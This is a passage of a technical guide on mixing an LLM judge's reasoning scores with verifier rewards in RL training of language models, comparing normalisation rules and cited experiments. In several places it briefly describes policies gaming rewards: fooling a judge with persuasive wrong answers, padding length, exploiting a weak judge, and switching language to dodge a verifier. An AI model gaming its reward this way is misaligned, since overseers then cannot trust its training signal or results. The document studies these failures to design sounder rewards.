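For the sum, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.56, so A's advantage is (1.5 − 0.75)/0.56, or 1.34. In the last rule, N_correct uses the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores and is zero for wrong answers.

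All four rules favour A. They differ on B, which is right by luck, and C, which is wrong but persuasive. The sum still reinforces B, though less than A. The product discourages B as strongly as it discourages C and D. This may suit a team that considers a lucky answer worthless, but it also means that a mistake by the judge can erase the reward for a correct answer. If only one of eight rollouts is correct and the judge wrongly fails it, all eight products are zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

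Normalising the two scores separately over the whole group gives the judge as much influence as the verifier, so C ties with B. Using the judge's score only for correct answers breaks the tie, because C gets no credit for the judge's mistake. B's combined score is zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

### Why correctness must outweigh the judge

In the sum, B ranks above C when λ < 1, ties with it at λ = 1, and ranks below it when λ > 1. A common safeguard is to choose λ so that every correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. With v equal to 0 or 1 and q between 0 and 1, this requires λ < 1.

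*Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models* (Jamwal and Bhat, 2026), a Stanford course project, calls this condition the Correctness Dominance Invariant. The judge's scores ranged from −1 to 1, and the reward also included up to 0.1 for correct formatting and penalties of up to 0.2. The worst correct answer therefore earned 0.9 − λ and the best wrong answer 0.1 + λ, so λ had to be below 0.4.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with four weights inside this limit. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy was 59.9% without the judge and 60.1% to 62.3% with it. On GSM8K, accuracy was 41.5% without the judge, 40.8% with a weight of 0.1, 42.1% with 0.25 and 42.6% with 0.35. Each weight had a single run of 100 steps, and the Countdown test had only 50 problems, so these differences could be noise.

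The condition has a gap when every answer in a group is wrong. Then v is 0 throughout and each reward is λq, with mean λ × mean(q) and standard deviation λ × sd(q). The advantage is

A = (λq − λ × mean(q)) / (λ × sd(q)) = (q − mean(q)) / sd(q)

When all four answers in a group are wrong and the judge passes one, normalising rewards within the group cancels the judge's weight, λ. The passed answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether λ is 0.5 or 0.01. A lone correct answer in a group of four gets the same advantage when the verifier is the only source of reward. Yu and colleagues, who developed the RLR3 method for questions about images, similarly warn that if every response fails an essential criterion, within-group normalisation alone could stretch the group's scores to full credit.

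A related problem occurs when only a few answers are right. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct but the judge fails it, another is wrong but the judge passes it, and the other six are wrong and the judge fails them. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and six zeros, and the advantages are +2.34, +0.90 and −0.54 for each of the six. The correct answer ranks first, as the condition requires, but training still reinforces the wrong answer that the judge passed, because its reward is above the group's mean.

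One remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Jamwal and Bhat used an algorithm called RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and doesn't divide by anything. If their judge gave one of four wrong answers a score of 1 and the rest 0, a weight of 0.35 would give that answer an advantage of 0.35, compared with 1 for a lone correct answer. The disadvantage is that the judge's influence is equally small when every answer is correct, which is when a team most wants it. A remedy without this disadvantage is to count the judge's score only for correct answers:

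r = v + λvq

With λ = 0.5, the tank rewards become 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. C no longer gains anything from the judge, and a group in which every answer is wrong provides no signal. When every answer is correct, λ cancels as before, so the judge's scores alone determine the advantages.

### The general argument for separate normalisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *GDPO* why adding scores before normalising them loses information. Suppose two rollouts are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first rollout passes both and the second passes neither, their totals are 2 and 0. If the first passes only one and the second still passes neither, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO normalises the totals to +1 and −1 in both cases, so passing two tests earns no more than passing one. Normalising each score before adding gives +2 and −2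 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second.

GDPO adds the separately normalised scores and then normalises the totals across the whole training batch. The second normalisation keeps updates from growing with the number of rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

Normalising the two scores separately doesn't resolve every conflict between them. In one of the paper's examples, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one test and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO provides no learning signal. Under GDPO, the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which also cancel exactly, although the paper claims the advantages would be non-zero. If a judge passes every wrong answer in a group and fails every correct one, giving it equal influence therefore removes the verifier's signal altogether.

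In experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, scored 29.4% on AIME problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO shortened its solutions with almost no loss of accuracy.

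The researchers also found that giving an easy reward a low weight may not stop the model from prioritizing it. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 points. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. None of these rewards came from a judge, but the finding probably applies to a judge's score too, because sounding rigorous may be easier to learn than solving the problem.

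Applied to a judge, this combination gives N(v) + N(vq), so the tank solutions get +2.73, +0.42, −1.58 and −1.58. The order of operations matters. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check text against safety policies, multiplies a judge's score into the correctness reward and then uses GDPO to normalise the product and the other rewards. GDPO keeps the formatting reward from outweighing correctness, but a correct decision that the judge scores zero still looks the same as a wrong one, because the product is zero in both cases.

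Xie and colleagues had another reason to keep the rubric scores separate from the correctness reward in their step-by-step method. If the rubric scores affected the baseline for correctness, gaming the rubric could raise a rollout's overall advantage.

### Comparing correct answers only with each other

*PAPO* is the most thorough test of a judge combined with a verifier. Its advantage is the last rule in the table for the tank solutions:

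A = N(v) + N_correct(q)

The second term is zero for wrong answers, and for all answers when fewer than two are correct. The judge, which is also given a reference solution, therefore only needs to read correct responses. Training used 20,000 mathematics problems, split evenly across five difficulty levels, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

The researchers tested five policies with three runs each. The main benchmark was OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems.

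| Policy | Verifier alone | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with DAPO instead of GRPO | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2% | 73.4% |

On six benchmarks, including science questions and programming, PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Adding the judge's term to four other variants of GRPO improved OlympiadBench results by 2.6 to 5.9 points.

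The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model compare each method's best checkpoint. With the verifier alone, accuracy peaked at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090, while PAPO was still improving. The likely reason is that unanimous groups became more common. With the verifier alone, the share of rollouts with zero advantage, which carry no signal, rose from about 40% to 69% late in training. With PAPO it stayed at about 44%.

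The researchers then changed one part of the rule at a time for the same model.

| Rule | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 46.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 80.2% |
| Product | 46.7% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 80.2% |
| Judge normalised over the whole group, wrong answers scored 0 | 49.6% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 81.2% |
| Judge normalised among correct answers only | 51.3% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 82.3% |

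The third row is N(v) + N(vq), the rule that Liu and colleagues' results suggest. This rule would count the judge's score for C as zero, so it differs from the version in which C ties with B. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much harm it does to give wrong answers the judge's actual scores.

Groups in which every answer is correct can't explain the product's poor result, because in such a group the product equals q and N(v) is zero, so the two rules give identical advantages. *PAPO* attributes the result partly to these groups, where similar judge scores supposedly give almost no advantage. The difference has to arise in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge scores them 1, 1, 1 and 0.5.

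| Rule | Correct, score 1 | Correct, score 0.5 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| PAPO | +1.58 | −0.73 | −1 |

The product still slightly reinforces the flawed solution, whereas PAPO clearly discourages it. PAPO therefore gives the judge much more influence over correct answers. Halving the weight of the judge's term reduced OlympiadBench accuracy by about 3 points. Using four rollouts per problem instead of eight reduced it by about 4 points, because fewer groups had two correct answers to compare.

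This much influence could conflict with the principle that correctness comes first. If k of G answers are correct, the verifier's term puts correct answers G/√(k(G − k)) above wrong ones, and the judge's term can lower a correct answer by at most √(k − 1). With eight rollouts, the verifier's gap is always larger than the judge's maximum penalty, but sometimes only slightly. With 16, it can be smaller. For example, if ten answers are correct and the judge gives nine of them 1 and the other 0.5, the one scored 0.5 gets −2.23 in total, while the six wrong answers get only −1.29. A weight below about 0.68 on the judge's term prevents this in groups of 16.

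### Whether any extra signal would have done as well

The judge's scores let training continue when the verifier gives every answer the same mark, so random scores might have helped too. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's scores with other signals and kept the rest of the method. The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench in a matched set of runs.

| Signal in place of the judge's score | Best checkpoint | Step 1,090 |
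|---|---|---|
| None (verifier alone) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| The judge's score (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, among correct answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, over the whole group | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than using no judge. Normalisation gives a meaningless score as much influence as a good one, so a judge that ranks correct answers no better than chance would probably do similar harm. Rewarding length only among correct answers improved results briefly, then made them worse. Rewarding it in wrong answers as well made the model's performance collapse, which supports keeping wrong answers out of the comparison.

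Response length still needs monitoring, because PAPO's responses grew to about 4,600 tokens, while those of the product-trained policy reached about 1,700. Some of the extra length was useful checking. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's solutions contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on the verifier alone. The length control shows that favouring long answers can't produce a lasting gain in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out padding. The main results measure accuracy, so they don't show how much the share of correct solutions with unsound reasoning fell.

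### What wrong answers should receive

PAPO ignores the judge's scores for wrong answers. This avoids rewarding persuasive errors like C, but it also gives the policy no credit for coming within one subtraction of a perfect solution. The lost credit matters most on hard problems, because when every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from that group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before GRPO, and on 39.9% after one pass. On DAPO's harder problems, it failed every attempt on 82.9% before GRPO.

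Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, let the scorer rank wrong answers without raising their average. Their method, PROGRS, uses

A = N(v) + λs

where s is q for a correct answer, and q minus the average q of the group's wrong answers for a wrong one. With λ = 0.5, the tank solutions get +1.5, +1, −0.75 and −1.25. C does better than D, but both remain well below B.

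In the researchers' example, a model assumes that four variables are equal and reaches a wrong maximum through orderly steps. The response has a raw score of 0.736, but the wrong answers in its group average 0.643, so its bonus before weighting is only 0.093. The scores come from a PRM with 7 billion parameters, not from a judge with a rubric, and they include a penalty when the PRM's confidence varies sharply between neighbouring steps.

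With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and eight rollouts, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% for DAPO. Without centring, PROGRS reached 67.8%, so uncentred scores were no better than having no PRM. Centring subtracts a number only from the scores of wrong rollouts. This makes wrong answers as a whole less likely, which probably explains much of the benefit. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe centring as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every rollout.

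PROGRS is less suited to removing solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. Correct answers keep their raw scores, so in a group of correct answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, all get positive advantages, and training reinforces even those that scored 0.3.

VeriGate uses the verifier alone when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a process reward model (PRM) only when every answer is wrong. In that case, it scores each step by adding the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, then normalises these sums over every step in the group. It gives no signal when all the answers are correct, because its developers consider those problems solved.

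Rewarding each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps gives early steps credit for what they lead to, but it also favours solutions with many steps. The first step of a ten-step solution in which every step scores 0.5 gets 5, while the first step of a four-step solution in which every step scores 0.9 gets 3.6.

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 24.8% accuracy over six benchmarks with GRPO and 27.8% with VeriGate. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 42.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with VeriGate. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% because they average the relative gains on each benchmark. Using the PRM's step scores on every problem without the verifier reduced the smaller model's average to 21.7%. Adding the verifier's result to every step score, with various weights, did not consistently improve results.

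These methods differ most clearly when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. In the first case below, all four answers are correct and the judge passes two. In the second, all four are wrong and the judge passes one. The row for VeriGate treats each solution as a single step.

| Rule | All correct: passed / failed | All wrong: passed / failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
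| Sum, any weight | +1 / −1 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| Product | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Separate normalisation over the whole group | +1 / −1 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| PAPO | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| PROGRS, λ = 0.5 | +0.5 / 0 | +0.38 / −0.13 |
| VeriGate | 0 / 0 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

PROGRS doesn't divide the scores by their standard deviation, so its weight still controls how much they affect training when every answer in a group is wrong. VeriGate relies entirely on the scorer in that case. This is a reasonable risk if the scorer can recognise a nearly correct solution, but Agrawal and colleagues found that their PRM's scores matched correctness less well on harder problems, where groups with no correct answers are most likely. The PROGRS and VeriGate experiments used different policies, data and baselines, so their results don't show which treatment of wrong answers is better.

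### Experiments with the weight

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, 2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with different mixtures of process and outcome reward.

| Process weight | Outcome weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The process reward behind these figures came from a program rather than a judge, so the heavy process weight they seem to favour may be dangerous for a learned score. The program compared each intermediate calculation with a reference solution and penalised overly long answers, which makes this reward much harder to fool than a judge. The reward also depends on correctness, because the last reference calculation usually produces the final answer.

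The 0.1 mixture did worse than outcome reward alone, but this may be due to chance, because each mixture had one run. The weights also don't measure the process reward's actual influence. When every final answer in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the outcome reward is constant and the process weight cancels, so all three mixtures give the same advantages. Palandye and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the reasoning on 45 problems. It judged 60% of solutions valid with the 0.9 mixture, 40% with outcome reward alone and 22% with process reward alone, which suggests that even a small outcome weight may help keep solutions coherent.

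The early experiment in *Tulu 3* also used a plain sum, and adding a reward model's scores to the correctness reward made results noisier. The team trained with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network, the value model, predicts the expected reward. They compared the summed reward with correctness alone at six strengths of KL penalty. Correctness alone did better on GSM8K, and the noise was greatest in the average over all benchmarks. A general reward model was still useful as a starting point for the value model, and value models that started from one worked best.

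The experiment didn't test separate normalisation, a condition on correctness or a scorer trained to check steps. *TDRM* (2025) added a trained PRM to a rule-based reward, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 35.8% to 36.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests the earlier failure doesn't apply to every learned score.

Instead of fixing the weight, a team can make it depend on whether the reasoning helps. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to write only the reasoning, which a second, frozen model used to produce the answer. Their reward is

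r = 0.5v + 0.5qu

where q is a trained reward model's score for the reasoning, and u is the frozen model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. If the reasoning raises success from 40% to 90% and scores 0.8, the second term is 0.2. If it lowers success by 40 points and scores 0.9, the term is −0.18, so reasoning that looks good but misleads loses the most.

Han and colleagues' method improved average accuracy for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters by 2.0 to 2.6 points on programming and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics, compared with training on the verifier alone. It requires running the frozen model several times per rollout, and it does little on easy problems. If the frozen model always succeeds without help, u can't be above zero, so the method can't reward the sounder of two correct solutions.

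### Which rule to use

The choice depends mainly on which groups are common in training and how well the judge did in the earlier tests.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Many groups are all correct, but some of the reasoning is unsound | N(v) + λN_correct(q) |
| The training software accepts only one reward per rollout | v + λvq |
| A right answer with a broken derivation is useless to the reader, and the judge rarely fails sound work | v × q |
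| Most groups are all wrong, and the judge can rank wrong solutions | The verifier in mixed groups, the judge in all-wrong groups |
| The judge ranks correct solutions little better than chance | The verifier alone |

The first rule is the best default for a team worried about correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. PAPO's tests support a weight of 1 with eight rollouts per problem, and larger groups need a lower weight. If every solution is wrong in most groups, using easier problems may be safer than relying on the judge. A team that does rely on the judge should measure its selection error on pairs of wrong solutions, since a low error on pairs of correct ones doesn't show that it can distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one.

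Normalisation also enlarges small differences in the judge's scores. In the earlier example of four equally good solutions scored 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, setting a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation reduces the last solution's advantage from +1.73 to +0.15. Using only a few score levels, like PAPO's three, makes the judge less likely to give equally good solutions different scores.

A team that also scores clarity can extend the first rule, though nobody has tested this extension. The team would normalise the clarity scores only among solutions that pass both the verifier and the soundness judge, then add them with a smaller weight.

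The tank group is a useful test of the code before training. With the first rule and λ = 1, the advantages should be 2, 0, −1 and −1, or about 1.57, 0.16, −0.87 and −0.87 if the code computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of rollouts. A second test with four wrong answers, one of which the judge passes, should return four zeros.

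## What to do when the judge and the verifier disagree

When the judge and the verifier disagree, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. The likely cause depends on the subject, the judge and how good the policy has become, so a team can't always trust the same one. The safest default is to let the judge withhold reward from an answer that passed the verifier, but not grant reward to one that failed. Only a better check of the answer itself should overturn a failure.

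### Seven causes of disagreement

| Verifier | Judge | Cause | Tank example | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Lucky solution | B's two errors cancel | A program or a person confirms a wrong line |
| Pass | Fail | Verifier accepted a wrong answer | A 10% tolerance lets 110 pass | A stricter checker or extra tests reject the answer |
| Pass | Fail | Judge missed a valid method | "The leak takes 5 minutes of filling" | The judge can't quote a false line |
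| Fail | Pass | Late slip | C's 180 − 60 = 110 | Everything before the last line is sound |
| Fail | Pass | Parsing failure | "0.12 cubic metres" | A second checker finds the answers equal |
| Fail | Pass | Wrong reference answer | The answer key says 130 | Stronger models independently reach 120 |
| Fail | Pass | Fooled judge | D's 240, confidently explained | The plan itself is wrong |

When a solution is lucky, neither scorer needs fixing, because the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. The same may be true of a late slip if the judge gives partial credit. The other five causes of disagreement are faults in the reward.

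The judge and the verifier can also agree when one of them is faulty. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2. The model uses the circumference formula, 2πr, which happens to give the right value, and writes the answer as "4pi". A rule-based verifier fails the response because it can't match "4pi" with "4π", and a judge fails it because the formula is wrong. Repairing the verifier would improve the reward, even though the two would then disagree.

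A verifier's typical error rates help narrow down the cause of a disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones. On general-science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Unit tests tend to accept wrong programs, because these can pass the few inputs tested. Language models that check answers also tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

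When the judge passes a solution that the verifier fails, the verifier can become more likely to be wrong as the policy improves. Suppose the verifier fails 10% of right answers and all wrong ones. The judge passes 90% of solutions with right answers and 10% of those with wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the verifier's. If 500 of 1,000 rollouts have right answers, the judge passes 95 that the verifier failed, and 45 of these are right. Once the policy gets 900 right, there are 91 such disagreements, and 81 are right. A team that checked these disagreements only at the start would underestimate how often the verifier is wrong in these cases later.

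### Finding the cause in a sample

When the verifier rejects an answer, the easiest test is to check whether it extracted the answer given in the solution. If it didn't, the fault is in the parsing. If it did, a second checker can compare that answer with the reference symbolically or numerically. The second checker's settings affect the result. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites.

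If the policy's answer really differs from the reference answer, a stronger model should solve the problem several times without seeing the reference. Agreement among the policy's own rollouts is weaker evidence, since they tend to share mistakes. If the stronger model's solutions support the reference, the position of the first wrong line in the policy's reasoning shows whether the policy made a late slip after sound work or the judge missed an earlier error.

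When the verifier accepts an answer but the judge rejects the reasoning, the team should test the answer again before reading the argument. Extra tests can expose a wrong program, and rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One passed answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. If the answer passes again, the judge should quote the line it objects to. A program can confirm that 12 × 15 isn't 170, but an objection such as "this step lacks rigour" needs checking by a person, or by a judge that has seen a reference solution using the same method.

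### Dropping rollouts that send mixed signals

PROF (process consistency filter) uses disagreements to select the rollouts the policy trains on. Ye, Yu and colleagues describe it in *Beyond Correctness* and use a 7-billion-parameter PRM as the scorer. A different paper, the one on continuing partial solutions, has the same main title.

1. Sample more rollouts than the update needs, for example eight for an update on four.
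2. Run the verifier on each rollout. Have the PRM score every step, treating each new line as a step, and average the scores.
3. Separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. Decide how many to keep from each group, as close to half and half as possible.
5. Keep the right answers with the highest averages. Among the wrong answers, a version called PROF-POS keeps a random selection, and PROF-BOTH keeps those with the lowest averages.
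6. Train on the remaining rollouts with the verifier's reward alone.

Suppose the average step scores for the tank solutions are 0.95 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.65 for C and 0.30 for D, and the update needs two solutions. PROF-BOTH keeps A and D, so training reinforces A, discourages D and ignores B and C. A scoring error can therefore remove a useful sample from the update, but it can't cause training to penalise a right answer.

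PROF doesn't help with groups in which every answer is right, because the solutions it keeps all earn the same reward.

| Policy | GRPO | PRM score added to reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the PRM's score to the reward did worse than using no PRM, and the 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write long, repetitive steps. With the Llama policy, PROF-BOTH also scored lower than GRPO, perhaps because the PRM was trained on Qwen's solutions. PROF-POS is the safer choice when the PRM wasn't trained on solutions in the policy's style.

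In these runs PROF sampled eight rollouts per problem and GRPO four, which favours PROF. In a separate comparison with equal compute, PROF still beat GRPO by almost two points. Filtering at random did only slightly better than GRPO, so most of the benefit came from the PRM's scores.

The filter is less precise than its results suggest. Claude judged 26.3% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions to be flawed. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that dropping half at random would have removed. By these figures, the filter also dropped about 44% of the sound solutions, and about two-thirds of what it dropped was sound.

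Filtering removes some kinds of correct solutions more than others. Ye and colleagues warn that a PRM biased towards certain reasoning patterns may filter out diverse but valid solutions. PROF also penalises correct solutions with only one step or with 30 or more, so it is likely to discard a sound argument written as a single paragraph. With the update size fixed at four, sampling more rollouts made the filtering stronger, and accuracy rose and then fell as their number grew to 16.

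Claude found flaws in 6% of the test solutions with correct answers from the model trained with PROF, and in 8% of those from the model trained with GRPO. The difference is small, and a language model did the grading.

The published algorithm for PROF-BOTH multiplies a wrong answer's average step score by −1 and keeps the answers with the lowest results. Taken literally, this keeps the wrong answers with the best steps, which is the opposite of what the paper's text describes, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

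### Requiring the answer and the derivation to pass

*PRIME* is stricter and rewards a rollout only if both the answer and the derivation are right. It is also a benchmark that tests whether judges can detect a faulty derivation when the answer is right.

Wang and colleagues began with more than 7 million university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. They kept those with a checkable answer that at least one of several leading models could reproduce. Various models wrote solutions, and GPT-OSS-120B judged each solution eight times. The benchmark includes only solutions on which its verdicts differed. Eighteen experts labelled about 2,530 of them, once for the answer alone and once for the answer and derivation together.

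| Judge | Accuracy on the answer | Accuracy on answer and derivation | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% | Not reported |

CompassVerifier, a model built to compare answers with references, does that nearly as well as the others but detects almost no faulty derivations. Even GPT-OSS-120B missed more than half of the lucky guesses, though the test was especially hard for it because the cases selected were those on which it had contradicted itself.

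The selection also affects the paper's best-known figure, that 16.98% of responses are lucky guesses. The published percentages are consistent with 429 lucky guesses among the benchmark's 2,527 solutions. The figure therefore describes solutions chosen because they were hard to judge, and it is a share of all responses, not just those with correct answers.

The training comparison used GPT-OSS-120B to check either the answer alone or both the answer and the derivation. The policies trained for 300 steps using PPO with 16 rollouts per problem. Checking the derivation as well raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for a 14-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, the smaller model improved from 21.0% to 29.6%.

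The smaller model improved on all seven benchmarks, but the larger model's accuracy on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. The paper doesn't explain the drop and reports only one result per setting, so the drop could be random variation between runs or a real loss of ability outside mathematics.

This reward multiplies the two scores, a rule that barely helped in PAPO's experiments. The results don't contradict each other, because the training algorithm, data and judge all differ. The verifier in *PRIME* was itself a language model that sometimes accepted wrong answers, and checking the derivation could catch some of those errors. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from rewarding fewer wrong answers, rather than fewer correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

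Wang and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on the benchmark predicted the trained policy's accuracy, with R² above 0.92 for both policy sizes. This result is based on five judges, and a judge's score on a fixed set of examples doesn't measure how accurate the judge will be once a policy learns to exploit it.

### Which errors do more damage

A team that can't remove every error needs to know which to remove first. The evidence on this seems contradictory, mostly because researchers have studied different kinds of error.

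Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors. Let J be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

J / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the policy still improves, only more slowly. If J is zero it learns nothing, and if J is negative it gets worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems showed the predicted change at zero.

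The formula may also explain why studies disagree about false rejections and false acceptances. Suppose the verifier makes one kind of error 20% of the time and never makes the other.

| Share of answers that are right | J/σ without errors | With false rejections | With false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.78 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.95 | 1.78 |

False rejections weaken the signal more on easy problems, and false acceptances weaken it more on hard ones. This fits two results that otherwise conflict. In the programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, clean training reached only 20.8% accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false rejections more damaging on the much easier GSM8K. The two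 studies probably differ in more than difficulty.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reported more tolerance of verifier errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed every test result in a group of rollouts. At a probability of 30%, the model's score fell by about two points on average, though the confidence intervals allow a larger drop. Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, so at 30% the average update keeps its direction but has only 40% of its strength. Reversing individual rollouts or tests scrambles the ranking within a group, and doing this at a rate of just 10% lowered the score by roughly four points.

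Gupta and Joshi cite the work of Plesner and colleagues as advice to put avoiding false acceptances first, but the experiment can't show which error is worse. Plesner and colleagues gave the two errors different rates, but still applied each error to a whole group. If every pass in a group becomes a fail, or every fail becomes a pass, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group, so swapping the two rates makes no difference.

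Training with real judges went worse than the results with random errors would predict. When a 30-billion-parameter model predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.704, and its score then fell while the scores the judge gave rose.

Wrong reference answers are a separate case because they cause the same error every time the problem is used. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on truly incorrect references lowered accuracy in mathematics by 8–10%. In database-query tasks, real annotator mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%. They argue that earlier reports of models learning from entirely wrong labels were invalid because some of those labels were right.

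The most harmful errors are ones the policy can learn to trigger, such as the planted words that Egashira and colleagues tested. In their experiments, even extreme false rejections only delayed learning. When their verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. False rejections do lasting harm when the policy cannot avoid them, for instance if the verifier rejects everything in one subject.

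A false acceptance that the policy can't exploit may do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied natural gaps in unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report in their review that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. They conclude that harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

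### Trusting only the rejections

If a check's rejections are reliable but its acceptances aren't, a team can train on the rejections alone. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this imbalance in Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that checked Olympiad solutions for errors. About 96% to 97% of the solutions the models rejected had wrong answers, but so did about 45% of those they accepted. The models rejected only 9% to 13% of all solutions with wrong answers.

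The method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. For each rejected response it minimises

w × (2/β) × log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where Δ is the log of the response's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under a fixed reference model, β sets how sharply the pressure fades, and w is the share of the group that the check didn't reject. The pressure fades once the response is much less likely than it was under the reference model. If the check accepts six of eight responses, w is 0.75. If it rejects all eight, w is zero, because the policy has shown no better alternative to move towards.

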